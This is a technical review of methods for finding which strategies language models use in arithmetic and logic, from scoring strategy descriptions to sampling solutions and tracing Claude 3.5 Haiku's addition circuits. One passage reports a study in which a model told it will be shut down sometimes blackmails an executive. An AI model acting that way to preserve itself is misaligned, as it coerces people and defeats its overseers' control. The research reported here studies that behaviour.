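There is also good evidence for using probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways to find out what a model has learned about language. The direct method is to give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". The other, which they call metalinguistic prompting, is to ask the model which word is most likely to come next. They used similar pairs of methods to test whether models favour plausible sentences over implausible ones, and grammatical sentences such as "Every child has studied" over ungrammatical ones such as "Every child have studied".

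Across six models and four kinds of task, the direct method nearly always did at least as well as asking the model. The answers also correlated less with the direct measurements as the prompts moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a model that answers a grammar question wrongly may still have the grammatical knowledge and have failed only to report it. They tested three kinds of prompts, all without worked examples, and acknowledge that adding examples might bring the two methods' results closer together.

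Later work has narrowed the accuracy gap between reading a model's probabilities directly and asking it questions, but the two methods remain distinct. Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models and found both methods accurate. But a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model, so there was no sign that it had special access to its own knowledge. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) notes that direct probabilities have tended to work better in smaller models and that asking works better as models grow, as would be expected if answering a question about language is an extra task that small models do poorly. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) treats the methods as separate tests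 of whether a model uses a rule and whether it knows the rule. It reports sentence probabilities both in total and per token, partly because the Ukrainian vocative is on average 0.46 tokens longer than the nominative.

Asking the model directly can also give the better answer. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.3 70B statistics about hospital workers and asked for the probability that one of them, Sam, had anxiety. The model put 99.96% of its probability on the correct option, 11%. When it had to continue a dialogue based on the same statistics, it called anxiety the most prevalent condition, then calculated a higher probability for burnout (14.56%) than for anxiety (10.54%). The probabilities that produced this reply accurately reflected what the model would write, even though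 they were a poor measure of what it could work out.

### Why scoring a description is not a direct measurement

The method Hu and Levy defend is direct because the strings it compares are themselves examples of the behaviour being studied. If "are" is more likely than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", the model is making the verb agree with the subject, at least in that sentence. Balter and colleagues also read their scores from token probabilities and never ask the model which strategy it uses, so their loss probe may look direct too, but the text it scores only describes a strategy.

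A strategy description is a statement about a behaviour, so scoring one is like testing subject-verb agreement by giving the model "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities of "Plural: use a verb that matches several things" and "Singular: use a verb that matches one thing". A model that always gets agreement right could still give either description the higher probability. A more direct test for multiplication would compare the probabilities of actual working, such as "40 × 36 = 1,440" and "6 × 7 = 42, write 2, carry 4". Wording would still matter, because each piece of working can be written in many ways. Counting strategies in sampled solutions avoids this problem because the model generates its own wording.

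The comparison also lacks a control that grammar tests rely on. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat the probability of a sentence as the product of two influences, how likely its message is and how the speaker puts the message into words:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

The sum runs over possible messages *m* and over whether the wording follows the grammar (*g* = 1) or contains an error (*g* = 0). If two sentences convey nearly the same message, P(m) affects both equally and the difference in probability mostly reflects grammar. Otherwise, the difference can mostly reflect the message. For example, GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. Tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English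 and Chinese supported the framework, including its prediction that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they aren't paired by meaning.

Descriptions of different strategies have different messages, so they can't form pairs of this kind. Their losses depend on how well the strategy suits the problem, how often people write about it, and how common the chosen words are. The correct and incorrect calculation steps that Balter and colleagues scored are much better matched, since only a number differs. That may be why the correct step scored better almost every time.

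### The gaps between strategies and between paraphrases

To measure how much wording matters, Balter and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the losses across paraphrases of the same description for each problem, then averaged the results. The table compares this spread with decomposition's lead over the next most likely description, in nats per token.

| Model and format | Runner-up | Decomposition's lead | Spread across paraphrases |
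|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, text | Rounding | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| 30B, image | Columns | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 235B, text | Rounding | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 235B, image | Rounding | 0.75 | 0.45 |

In the 30B model, rewording a description typically changes its loss about six times as much as switching from decomposition to the runner-up does. In the 235B model, the two changes are about equal with text, but with images switching clearly changes the loss more than rewording does.

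Small differences per token become large ones over a whole sentence. If each description has 12 tokens, the 30B model's lead of 0.062 per token with text makes the decomposition description about twice as likely as the rounding description (e^(12 × 0.062) ≈ 2.1). The 235B model's lead of 0.41 makes it about 130 times as likely. Wording alone can have almost as large an effect, since a paraphrase whose loss is one standard deviation above average is about 120 times less likely than the average paraphrase, even though the strategy is the same.

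The study's standard errors don't cover variation from wording. They measure how much the averages would change with a different sample of problems. For the 30B model with text they are 0.01 to 0.02 nats, so even the lead of 0.06 would probably hold with different problems. But the same few sentences appear with every problem, so testing 10,000 problems instead of 144 would shrink the standard errors without making the result any less dependent on those sentences.

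Balter and colleagues don't report how many paraphrases they used, but we can roughly estimate the standard error over wordings by assuming four per strategy and treating them as a random sample of possible wordings. With text, the standard error of decomposition's lead over rounding would be about 0.26 nats in the 30B model and 0.29 in the 235B model, so the lead would be a quarter of a standard error and 1.4 standard errors, respectively. With images, the 235B model's lead would be about 2.3 standard errors. On this estimate, the evidence that decomposition descriptions are generally more likely is negligible for the smaller model and moderate for the larger one. Decomposition came first in all four conditions, but these results aren't independent because the conditions use the same sentences.

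### The style-shift test

Balter and colleagues anticipated the objection that their probe responds to familiar wording. They replaced the paraphrases with a new set in a different style and checked how often the description with the lowest loss matched the strategy each problem was designed for. They argued that the match rate should fall sharply if the probe depended mainly on wording.

| Model and format | Match rate, original wording | Match rate, new style | Spread across paraphrases, new style |
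|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, text | 34.0% | 31.2% | 0.71 |
| 30B, image | 33.3% | 34.0% | 0.66 |
| 235B, text | 28.5% | 30.6% | 0.71 |
| 235B, image | 30.6% | 32.6% | 0.67 |

The match rates changed by less than three percentage points, while the spread grew by at least half. Balter and colleagues compare the new style to a change of accent, which makes the signal noisier but usually doesn't change which strategy it indicates.

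However, the match rates had little room to fall because they were already close to chance. The problems come from three groups of roughly equal size, so a probe that chose decomposition every time, or picked at random, would match about a third of them. With 144 problems, chance alone would typically move a random guesser's rate up or down by about four points, and all eight rates are within about five points of a third. The probe could choose different strategies on most problems under two sets of descriptions and still produce these match rates.

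This comparison depends on how Balter and colleagues counted problems where the neutral opening had the lowest loss. They don't say, but they probably ignored the neutral opening and compared only the three strategy descriptions. In the 235B model, the loss of every description is on average more than 1.4 nats per token higher than that of the neutral opening. If problems where the neutral opening had the lowest loss counted as misses, the match rate should be close to zero instead of around 30%.

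For the 235B model, the probe may give nearly the same answer on every problem. A standard error of 0.01 nats over 144 problems implies that a description's loss typically varies by only about 0.12 nats between problems. Decomposition leads by 0.41 nats, so it probably ranks first on most text problems regardless of their factors. The style-shift test would be more convincing if it showed how often the two sets of paraphrases produced the same top-ranked strategy for the same problem.

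### Comparing one description across problems

Holtzman and colleagues also tried removing the competition. They reversed the questions in COPA, a test of cause and effect, so that the options became the context and the model scored a single fixed string. One original question compares the probabilities of "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". Its reversed form compares the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the option's log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original form. In the reversed form, the log-probability of "the bar closed" was about −12 with either wording.

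The loss probe could do something similar by keeping the description fixed and changing the problem. Take the description x_h of strategy *h* after two problems, c₁ and c₂. Using the decomposition of its probability into how often the model uses the strategy and how often it then announces it in these words,

p(x_h | c₁) / p(x_h | c₂) = [p(h | c₁) / p(h | c₂)] × [p(x_h | h, c₁) / p(x_h | h, c₂)]

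The last factor is 1 if a model that uses the strategy is equally likely to announce it in these words on both problems. This assumption is much weaker than the one needed to rank strategies, which requires the model to be equally likely to announce different strategies in different sentences. The description's length and its baseline in the PMI correction no longer matter, since both are the same for the two problems. Subtracting the neutral opening's loss on each problem now helps, because it removes changes that affect any opening.

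Suppose, using invented numbers, that the decomposition description has a loss of 6.4 per token after both 47 × 36 and 49 × 51, while the rounding description has a loss of 7.1 after 47 × 36 and 6.6 after 49 × 51. The neutral opening is the same for both problems. The loss probe would choose decomposition both times. But a 12-token rounding description would be about 400 times as likely after 49 × 51 as after 47 × 36, which at least suggests that the model connects 49 × 51 with rounding.

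The published results allow a rough version of this comparison. The first figure in each cell below is a description's share over all 144 test problems, which is approximate because it is calculated from average losses. The second is the share that Balter and colleagues report for the problems labelled with that strategy.

| Model and format | Decomposition | Rounding | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
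| 30B, text | 28.7% → 27.9% | 27.0% → 26.5% | 26.9% → 25.8% |
| 30B, image | 20.3% → 22.3% | 9.7% → 10.5% | 19.1% → 17.8% |
| 235B, text | 15.5% → 15.2% | 10.3% → 12.4% | 6.5% → 5.9% |
| 235B, image | 16.1% → 18.7% | 7.6% → 8.8% | 7.1% → 6.8% |

The rounding description does better on the problems meant for it in three of the four rows, most clearly in the 235B model with text. The decomposition description does better on its problems only with images, and the column description does slightly worse on its problems in all four rows. In the 30B model with text, no description does better on the problems meant for it. Averages are a crude basis for these comparisons, but the losses for individual problems would allow a proper test without running the models again.

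As with the trap problems, even a clear gain could come from a learned association between certain numbers and certain words. The comparison also no longer addresses the original question of which strategy the model favours overall, because it doesn't compare descriptions of different strategies.

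## Strategies in free solutions and the effect of forcing an opening

The direct way to find out which strategy a model uses most overall is to let it solve problems freely, classify the strategy in each solution and count how often each strategy appears.

### Sampling and counting

Suppose a model writes 200 solutions to 47 × 36 and 124 of them use decomposition. The estimated share is 62%, with a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or 3.4 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 55% and 69%.

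The formula assumes that the solutions are independent. If the 200 solutions came from 20 problems, ten for each, and the model always used the same strategy on a given problem, the sample would have only 20 independent observations and the standard error would be 10.9 points.

The sampling settings also affect which strategies appear. Programs often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and then discard the least likely ones. Suppose the model gives 80% to an opening word that leads to decomposition and 20% to one that leads to rounding. At a temperature of 0.6, these become 91% and 9%. If the program then keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90%, a common setting, only the first word remains. Rounding would never appear in the sample, although the model gives it a probability of 20%. The deterministic decoding that Balter and colleagues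 used is an extreme case. Their solutions could show how the strategy varies between problems, but not how much it varies on a single problem.

### What classification errors do to the count

Two error rates determine how far a count can go wrong. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of real decompositions that the classifier labels as decompositions. Specificity, q₀, is the share of other solutions that it correctly labels as something else. If θ is the true share of decompositions, the classifier will on average report

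p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the classifier finds 95% of decompositions but also mislabels 30% of other solutions as decompositions, perhaps because column solutions contain similar partial products. An observed share of 62% then corresponds to a true share of 49%. The error is proportionally largest for rare strategies. If a model rounds in 5% of its solutions, a classifier that finds 90% of these but mislabels 10% of the rest will label 14% of all solutions as rounding.

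The correction makes the estimate less precise. In the first example, the denominator is 0.65, so the standard error grows from 3.4 to 5.3 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates can degrade sharply as the classifier gets worse, because their variance grows with the inverse square of this denominator. The error rates must also be estimated from a sample with known labels, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected share.

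Large samples usually need an automatic classifier, often another language model. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to propose thousands of contrasts between ways of reasoning, such as top-down and bottom-up, grouped them into six, and used a model to classify each response. Human raters found the results reasonable in 92–97% of cases, compared with 51% for an earlier list of four behaviours. But raters can more easily call a label reasonable after seeing it than choose the same label independently, so these figures don't measure the classifier's sensitivity and specificity.

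Multiplication should be easier to classify than most reasoning, because the intermediate numbers often reveal the strategy. A solution to 47 × 36 that contains 1,800 and 108 almost certainly rounds 47 to 50. Decompositions of 36 are harder to identify, because they share their partial products with column multiplication.

### Default strategies in logic puzzles

Mondorf and Plank (2024) made such counts for logic puzzles in *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*. They gave five open models 12 problems about coloured marbles in a box. A typical problem states that there is a blue marble if and only if there is a white one, that there is either a white marble or a red one but not both, and that there is a red marble if and only if there is a pink one. The model has to judge whether there must be a pink marble if there is a blue one.

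One strategy, supposition following, is to assume there is a blue marble and trace the consequences: there is a white marble, so there is no red one, so there is no pink one. Another, chain construction, is to link conditional statements: if blue then white, if white then not red, if not red then not pink.

Each model solved every problem five times, and two annotators labelled the 300 responses by hand. They agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa was 0.98, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Zephyr-7B used supposition following in 60% of its responses and chain construction in 18%, while Llama 2 70B used supposition following in 45% and chain construction in 50%. With 60 responses per model, a share near 50% has a standard error of at least 6.5 points, so the order of Llama's two main strategies could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much less plausible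 explanation for the difference between the models in chain construction.

The labels describe the method used in the text, regardless of how well the model carried it out. The models' accuracy was close to chance, and at most 32% of any model's responses contained sound reasoning. Mondorf and Plank also tried to train an automatic classifier on their labels, but it performed poorly on new responses.

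In *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025) then tested whether a prompt could change the strategy. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one prompt they left the strategy open, and in each of four others they requested a strategy and described its steps. For each prompt, they labelled 100 responses by hand from Phi-4, a 14B model from Microsoft, and R1-Distill, a 7B model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how often the responses used each strategy when it was requested and with the open prompt.

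| Strategy | Phi-4, requested | Phi-4, none requested | R1-Distill, requested | R1-Distill, none requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposition following | 99% | 88% | 81% | 64% |
| Chain construction | 61% | 12% | 53% | 11% |
| Compound (builds up intermediate conclusions) | 81% | 12% | 78% | 34% |
| Concatenation (joins statements into one conclusion) | 55% | 17% | 32% | 2% |

Both models clearly default to supposition following, and both can often write solutions using another strategy on request. The shares without a request add up to more than 100% because one response can show several strategies. The labelling rules treat words such as "suppose" and "link" as strong signs of a strategy, so a response might have received a strategy's label just for repeating words from the prompt.

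Requesting a strategy had little effect on accuracy. Phi-4 solved 47.2% of the puzzles without a request and between 45.1% and 49.0% with one. R1-Distill solved 63.4% without a request and between 61.4% and 63.0% with one. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models do not choose the best strategy for each puzzle by themselves. Balter and colleagues inferred a "well-tuned internal router" partly from the drop in accuracy after they trained Qwen3-VL on a single strategy. Prompting for a strategy in the logic puzzles caused no large drop, so taking the choice away from a model doesn't always cause one. The comparison is loose, since the models and tasks differ and many responses didn't follow the request.

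Zhang and colleagues also found that at least one of the four strategy prompts led Phi-4 to the right answer on 82.9% of the puzzles, and they suggest that choosing the right strategy each time could raise accuracy a lot. But four independent attempts, each with a 47% chance of success, would include a correct answer 92% of the time, so having four attempts could account for the whole gain even if no strategy suited any puzzle better than the others.

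### Recovering strategies without labels

Classifying solutions usually requires a list of strategies. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, instead try to recover strategies from a model's solutions without giving the training process any labels. They treat the strategy as a hidden variable *z*. A router r(z | x) takes a problem *x* and gives a probability distribution over values of *z*. A generator g(y | x, z) then writes a solution *y* based on the problem and the value drawn. Together they should reproduce the original model's distribution over solutions:

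p(y | x) ≈ ∫ r(z | x) g(y | x, z) dz

With three separate strategies, the integral would be a weighted sum. If the router gave 62% to decomposition, 30% to columns and 8% to rounding, the probability of a solution would be 0.62 times its probability under decomposition, plus 0.30 times its probability under columns, plus 0.08 times its probability under rounding.

To check the method, Altabaa and Lafferty needed a model whose strategies they knew, so they trained small Qwen2.5 models on six kinds of problem, using solutions that followed randomly chosen strategies. One kind was adding three-digit numbers. For 348 + 274, one strategy works from right to left with carries, another adds the hundreds, tens and ones separately to get 500, 110 and 12, and a third uses rounding.

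They then froze the trained model and sampled new solutions from it. They used a copy of the model with a LoRA adapter as both router and generator, and gave the generator *z* as an extra token. They used a second adapted copy only during training, to infer a distribution q(z | x, y) over the hidden variable from the problem and its finished solution.

The standard training objective for such a system is to minimise

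average of −log g(y | x, z) + KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ r(z | x))

The first term is the loss on the solution once *z* is known. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that grows as the inferred distribution moves away from the one the router gave before receiving the solution.

This objective does not reward the generator for using *z*. If three strategies are equally likely, knowing the strategy lowers the loss for predicting the solution by ln 3, or 1.10 nats. But storing the strategy in *z* adds an equal penalty, so the two cancel out. The generator also starts as a copy of a model that already predicts solutions well without *z*, so ignoring *z* requires the least change.

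Altabaa and Lafferty changed the objective by dividing the first term by the frozen model's average loss, multiplying the penalty by a factor β that can be small, and giving more weight to tokens with low probability under the frozen model.

In a 20-token solution, suppose the first token reveals the strategy and has a loss of 1.10 nats, while the other 19 have 0.01 each. Knowing the strategy removes 85% of the total 1.29 nats, so the gain is 0.85 when measured as a fraction of the frozen model's loss. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.11, so the gain from using *z* now exceeds the penalty. Weighting tokens in proportion to their surprise also raises the first token's share of the weight from 5% to 85%, which concentrates training on the point where the strategies diverge. When the researchers reversed the weights to favour predictable tokens, the recovered variable matched the known strategies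 less well.

The main test was to write a solution to one problem with a randomly drawn value of *z*, then reuse that value on another problem of the same kind. If *z* represents a strategy, both solutions should use the same one. With three equally common strategies, the solutions would match about a third of the time even if *z* had no effect. Under the new objective, reusing a value carried the strategy over to the other problem, and the models still wrote valid solutions. Models given standard training also wrote valid solutions, but *z* was either unused or unrelated to the strategy. Even in the successful models, the same region of *z* could correspond to different strategies for different kinds of problem.

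The method factors the distribution of a model's outputs but does not examine the circuitry that produces them. The researchers add the router and train it, so its success is not evidence that the original model contains one. Suppose one model works out each partial sum as it writes, while another finds the answer first and then writes matching steps. If both write the same solutions at the same rates, the method has the same samples to learn from.

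The benchmark also couldn't test whether a model adapts its strategy to the problem, because the strategies in the training data were random regardless of the numbers in the problem. Altabaa and Lafferty found that linear probes could recover the strategy from the frozen model's activations. But the probes worked best where the solution was already carrying out the strategy, and at those points a reader could also recover it from the text.

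### An improbable opener can work just as well

A model may still do well after an opening to which it assigns a low probability. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, ranked the 20 most probable first tokens of each solution, typically words like "First", "Let" and "To". They forced the model to begin with each one in turn, let it continue normally, and checked the final answer.

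In the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 31B, the top opener had an average probability of 0.995 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The twentieth-ranked opener had a probability of about 3 in 10 million. The model solved 96.66% of the problems when forced to start with the top opener and 96.63% when forced to start with the twentieth.

The top opener was about 3 million times as likely, a difference of 15 nats. In the larger Qwen3-VL model with text, the estimated gap between the neutral opening and the decomposition description is about as large. Two openings can therefore differ this much in likelihood and still lead to correct answers equally often. Gemma was the most striking case, but across the nine combinations of instruction-tuned models and datasets that Kim and No list, accuracy fell by at most 6.3 points between the first and twentieth openers.

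In the base version of Gemma, before instruction tuning, probability was less concentrated on one opener, and accuracy fell from 70.01% after the top opener to 55.30% after the twentieth. An opener's probability therefore gave some indication of how accurate the solution would be. Instruction tuning made one opener dominant and almost removed this relationship.

Reinforcement learning may contribute to this pattern. In a common form, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and every token in a successful solution receives the same credit. The most common opener appears in many successful solutions, so training can make it more common whether or not it helped. Kim and No observed that the top opener became more probable during such training, although they note that one can't tell from the two versions of Gemma which stage of training caused the difference.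 If the same happened to Qwen3-VL, an opening's loss might largely reflect a habit of phrasing.

Openers still affect the rest of the solution. After the researchers removed the first token, solutions that had started with the twentieth opener varied more in meaning than ordinary solutions. A mixture of all 20 openers produced the most variety. But the researchers' measure compares the meaning of whole texts, so it doesn't show whether the strategy changed.

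### Inserted sentences and resampled sentences

A strategy description contains much more information than "Let" or "First", so it could affect the continuation more strongly. The closest evidence is in *Thought Branches*, where Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted whole sentences into models' chains of thought. In one scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant is given information that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and it sometimes blackmails the executive. The researchers inserted sentences that might make blackmail less likely, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern.

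Some of these sentences were off-policy, meaning the researchers wrote them by hand or took them from another model or from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy sentences, they had the model generate many candidates at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning. They compared the text just before and after each insertion. The table gives the results for the blackmail scenario and for problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan.

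| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored about a quarter of the off-policy sentences but only 11.4% of the resampled ones. Their effects on the final decision differed much more. Off-policy sentences usually changed the blackmail rate very little, while resampled ones reduced it more, by up to 100%. Since most off-policy sentences changed the plan at first, the models must often have returned to their earlier plan.

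Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent construct insertions with access to the model's log-probabilities, but these still had less effect than resampled sentences. So in the loss probe, even the paraphrase with the lowest loss may not affect the model the way its own writing would.

In maths, by contrast, models ignored handwritten sentences least often and resampled ones most often, although the resampled sentences had a slightly larger average effect (3.84 on the researchers' five-point scale, against about 3.5 for the others). Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context. We therefore can't assume that Qwen3-VL would ignore a forced description of column multiplication. A description at the start might also have more influence than a sentence in the middle, because the model hasn't yet started following a plan.

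### Letting the model continue after a description

The loss probe stops once it has scored the description, so it can't tell us what the model would write next. The overall share of a strategy *h* on a problem *c* depends on both the probability of each opening *o* and what follows it:

p(h | c) = Σ p(o | c) × p(h | c, o), summed over all openings *o*

When one opener has a probability of 0.995, as in the instruction-tuned Gemma, nearly all of this sum comes from the solutions that follow it. All other openers together can change a strategy's share by at most half a percentage point. By the earlier estimate for 12-token texts, the decomposition description has a probability of about 10⁻³³ in the larger Qwen3-VL model. Even if the model decomposed every time after this description, those solutions would add practically nothing to decomposition's share. The strategy the model favours depends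 on what it does after its usual openings, which the probe doesn't examine.

A researcher could extend the probe by forcing the model to open with each description, sampling 200 continuations and classifying them. Suppose the model then decomposed in 95% of solutions after the decomposition description and used columns in 90% after the column description. The descriptions would be acting as instructions, much like the prompts that raised Phi-4's use of the compound strategy from 12% to 81%. This would support the assumption that the model opens with a description only when it goes on to use that strategy. But it wouldn't show which strategy the model uses when no opening is forced, since the model would follow either description.

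If the model instead used decomposition in 60% of solutions that began with the column description, the assumption would fail, and the loss of that description would be a poor measure even of how likely the model is to write that it will use columns and then use them.

In an on-policy version, the researcher would search free solutions for sentences in which the model states a strategy, such as "Let me break 47 into 40 and 7". The researcher could resample from just before such a sentence and compare the continuations that contain a similar statement with those that don't. If continuations in both groups split the number equally often, the statement would have little influence on the written strategy. The search would also collect wordings the model actually uses, and scoring those would test the loss probe more fairly than scoring sentences written by the experimenters.

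## Arithmetic circuits: Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition and its explanation

A sentence such as "Let me break 47 into 40 and 7" may steer the rest of a solution, but it doesn't show how the model gets from 40 × 36 to 1,440, a step that happens in the activations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compares this kind of internal computation with the model's own account of it, using 36 + 59 as the example. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

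### What an attribution graph contains

Language models of this kind alternate between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. MLP neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network to imitate the MLPs using units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as numbers ending in 6. The network trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has up to 30 million features.

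An attribution graph shows how these features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate output tokens and error nodes, which make up for whatever the imitation gets wrong. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activity of *s* and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. If they are 3, 2 and −1, the total is 4, and the feature is active if 4 exceeds its threshold.

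This simple addition works only because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values. The graph therefore shows what information attention moved to a position, but not why attention moved it there.

A full graph can have millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the nodes that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, while the share of behaviour that the graph explains falls by only 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand. To test the result, they suppress one group in the original model and check whether the other groups and the answer change as the graph predicts.

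### From 36 + 59 to 95

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each feature does, the researchers recorded its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

One path through the graph is approximate. Features for the rough size of each number feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. Another path deals with the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, and the combined paths produce 95. (Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision.)

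The features for pairs of endings act as a lookup table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs an intermediate step like this. A feature's input is one contribution from the first number plus another from the second. If f(x, y) is the input for x + y, then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

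Experiments on the original model mostly agreed with the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path shut down, but the estimate near 92 stayed largely intact and the model answered 98. Suppressing the features for rough size weakened the estimate but spared the last digit. The final 8 in 98 looks as if the model had added 9 to itself. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to itself would suggest, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits.

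The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to add, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

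### The model's account of carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to give 36 + 59 in one word. After it answered 95, they asked it to explain briefly how it got that. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The graph for the answer in this conversation had the same kinds of features as the graph for the shorter prompt.

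They attribute the mismatch to the model learning the two skills differently. It learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, most of which people wrote, but it learns to calculate because training adjusts its weights until the answers are right, whatever circuits result. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that the model gets no hints about how to do sums "in its head" and so develops its own methods.

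Neither paper scored strategy descriptions, but the loss probe would probably indicate that the model carries, which matches the model's own explanation. People describe carrying far more often than they describe combining a rough estimate with a table of last digits, so a description such as "Add the ones, then carry to the tens" should have a lower loss than "Estimate the total, then find the last digit".

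This is still an inference. Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its method when asked about it, whereas the loss probe scores descriptions before any answer, and the losses might rank the descriptions differently there. Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model to test this on, because its token probabilities are available and researchers have also traced how it adds.

### How wrong is the explanation?

Part of the explanation fits the graph, since column addition also starts with a remembered one-digit sum, 6 + 9 = 15. But in column addition the tens digit depends on the ones digits, because the 1 from 15 is carried, whereas in the graph it comes from an estimate of the whole sum. This estimate remained largely intact when the researchers suppressed the last-digit path.

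The altered answers, 98 and 91, don't distinguish the two methods, since both keep the original tens digit and 9 + 9 would also produce a carry. A sharper test would replace the features for "ends in 9" with those for "ends in 0", so that the last digit of the sum becomes 6. A model that carries would then have nothing to carry and should answer 86. An estimate near 92 would favour 96, which is closer to 92 than 86 is.

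The graph is also incomplete, so the model could compute a carry that the graph doesn't show. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are the successes. They say that even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

*Addition in Four Movements*, a 2025 study of three-digit sums, used linear probes to detect carries in a model's activations. The probes' accuracy began to rise around layer 14 and approached 100% by layer 19. But probes for the sum itself also became much more accurate around layer 19, and anyone who knows both numbers and their sum can work out where the carries were. The result therefore doesn't show that the model calculates by carrying.

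A model may also reach the same answer by several routes at once. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about √144, and the model still answered 12. If Claude 3.5 Haiku has redundant routes for addition, its explanation might describe one that contributes little to the answer.

Haiku also gave its explanation after it had answered. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that such an explanation comes from a separate computation, which starts from the finished answer and need not use whatever produced it. When teachers ask "How did you get that?", a correct standard method is a good reply, and the same question was put to Haiku. The finding about Haiku doesn't apply to working written before an answer, because a model can use that working to reach the answer. *How Post-Training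 Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examines one such case, the carries in Olmo-3's additions.

The case is good evidence that a model can fluently describe a standard method while using a noticeably different one, but weaker evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku never carries digits when it adds.

### Other accounts of addition

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated half of the finding. They traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using the model's own neurons instead of a trained imitation of the model. For each last digit from 0 to 9, they found at least one neuron whose contribution to the answer separated sums ending in that digit from other sums. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 did so almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They also found neurons for the tens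 digit and for whether the sum is even.

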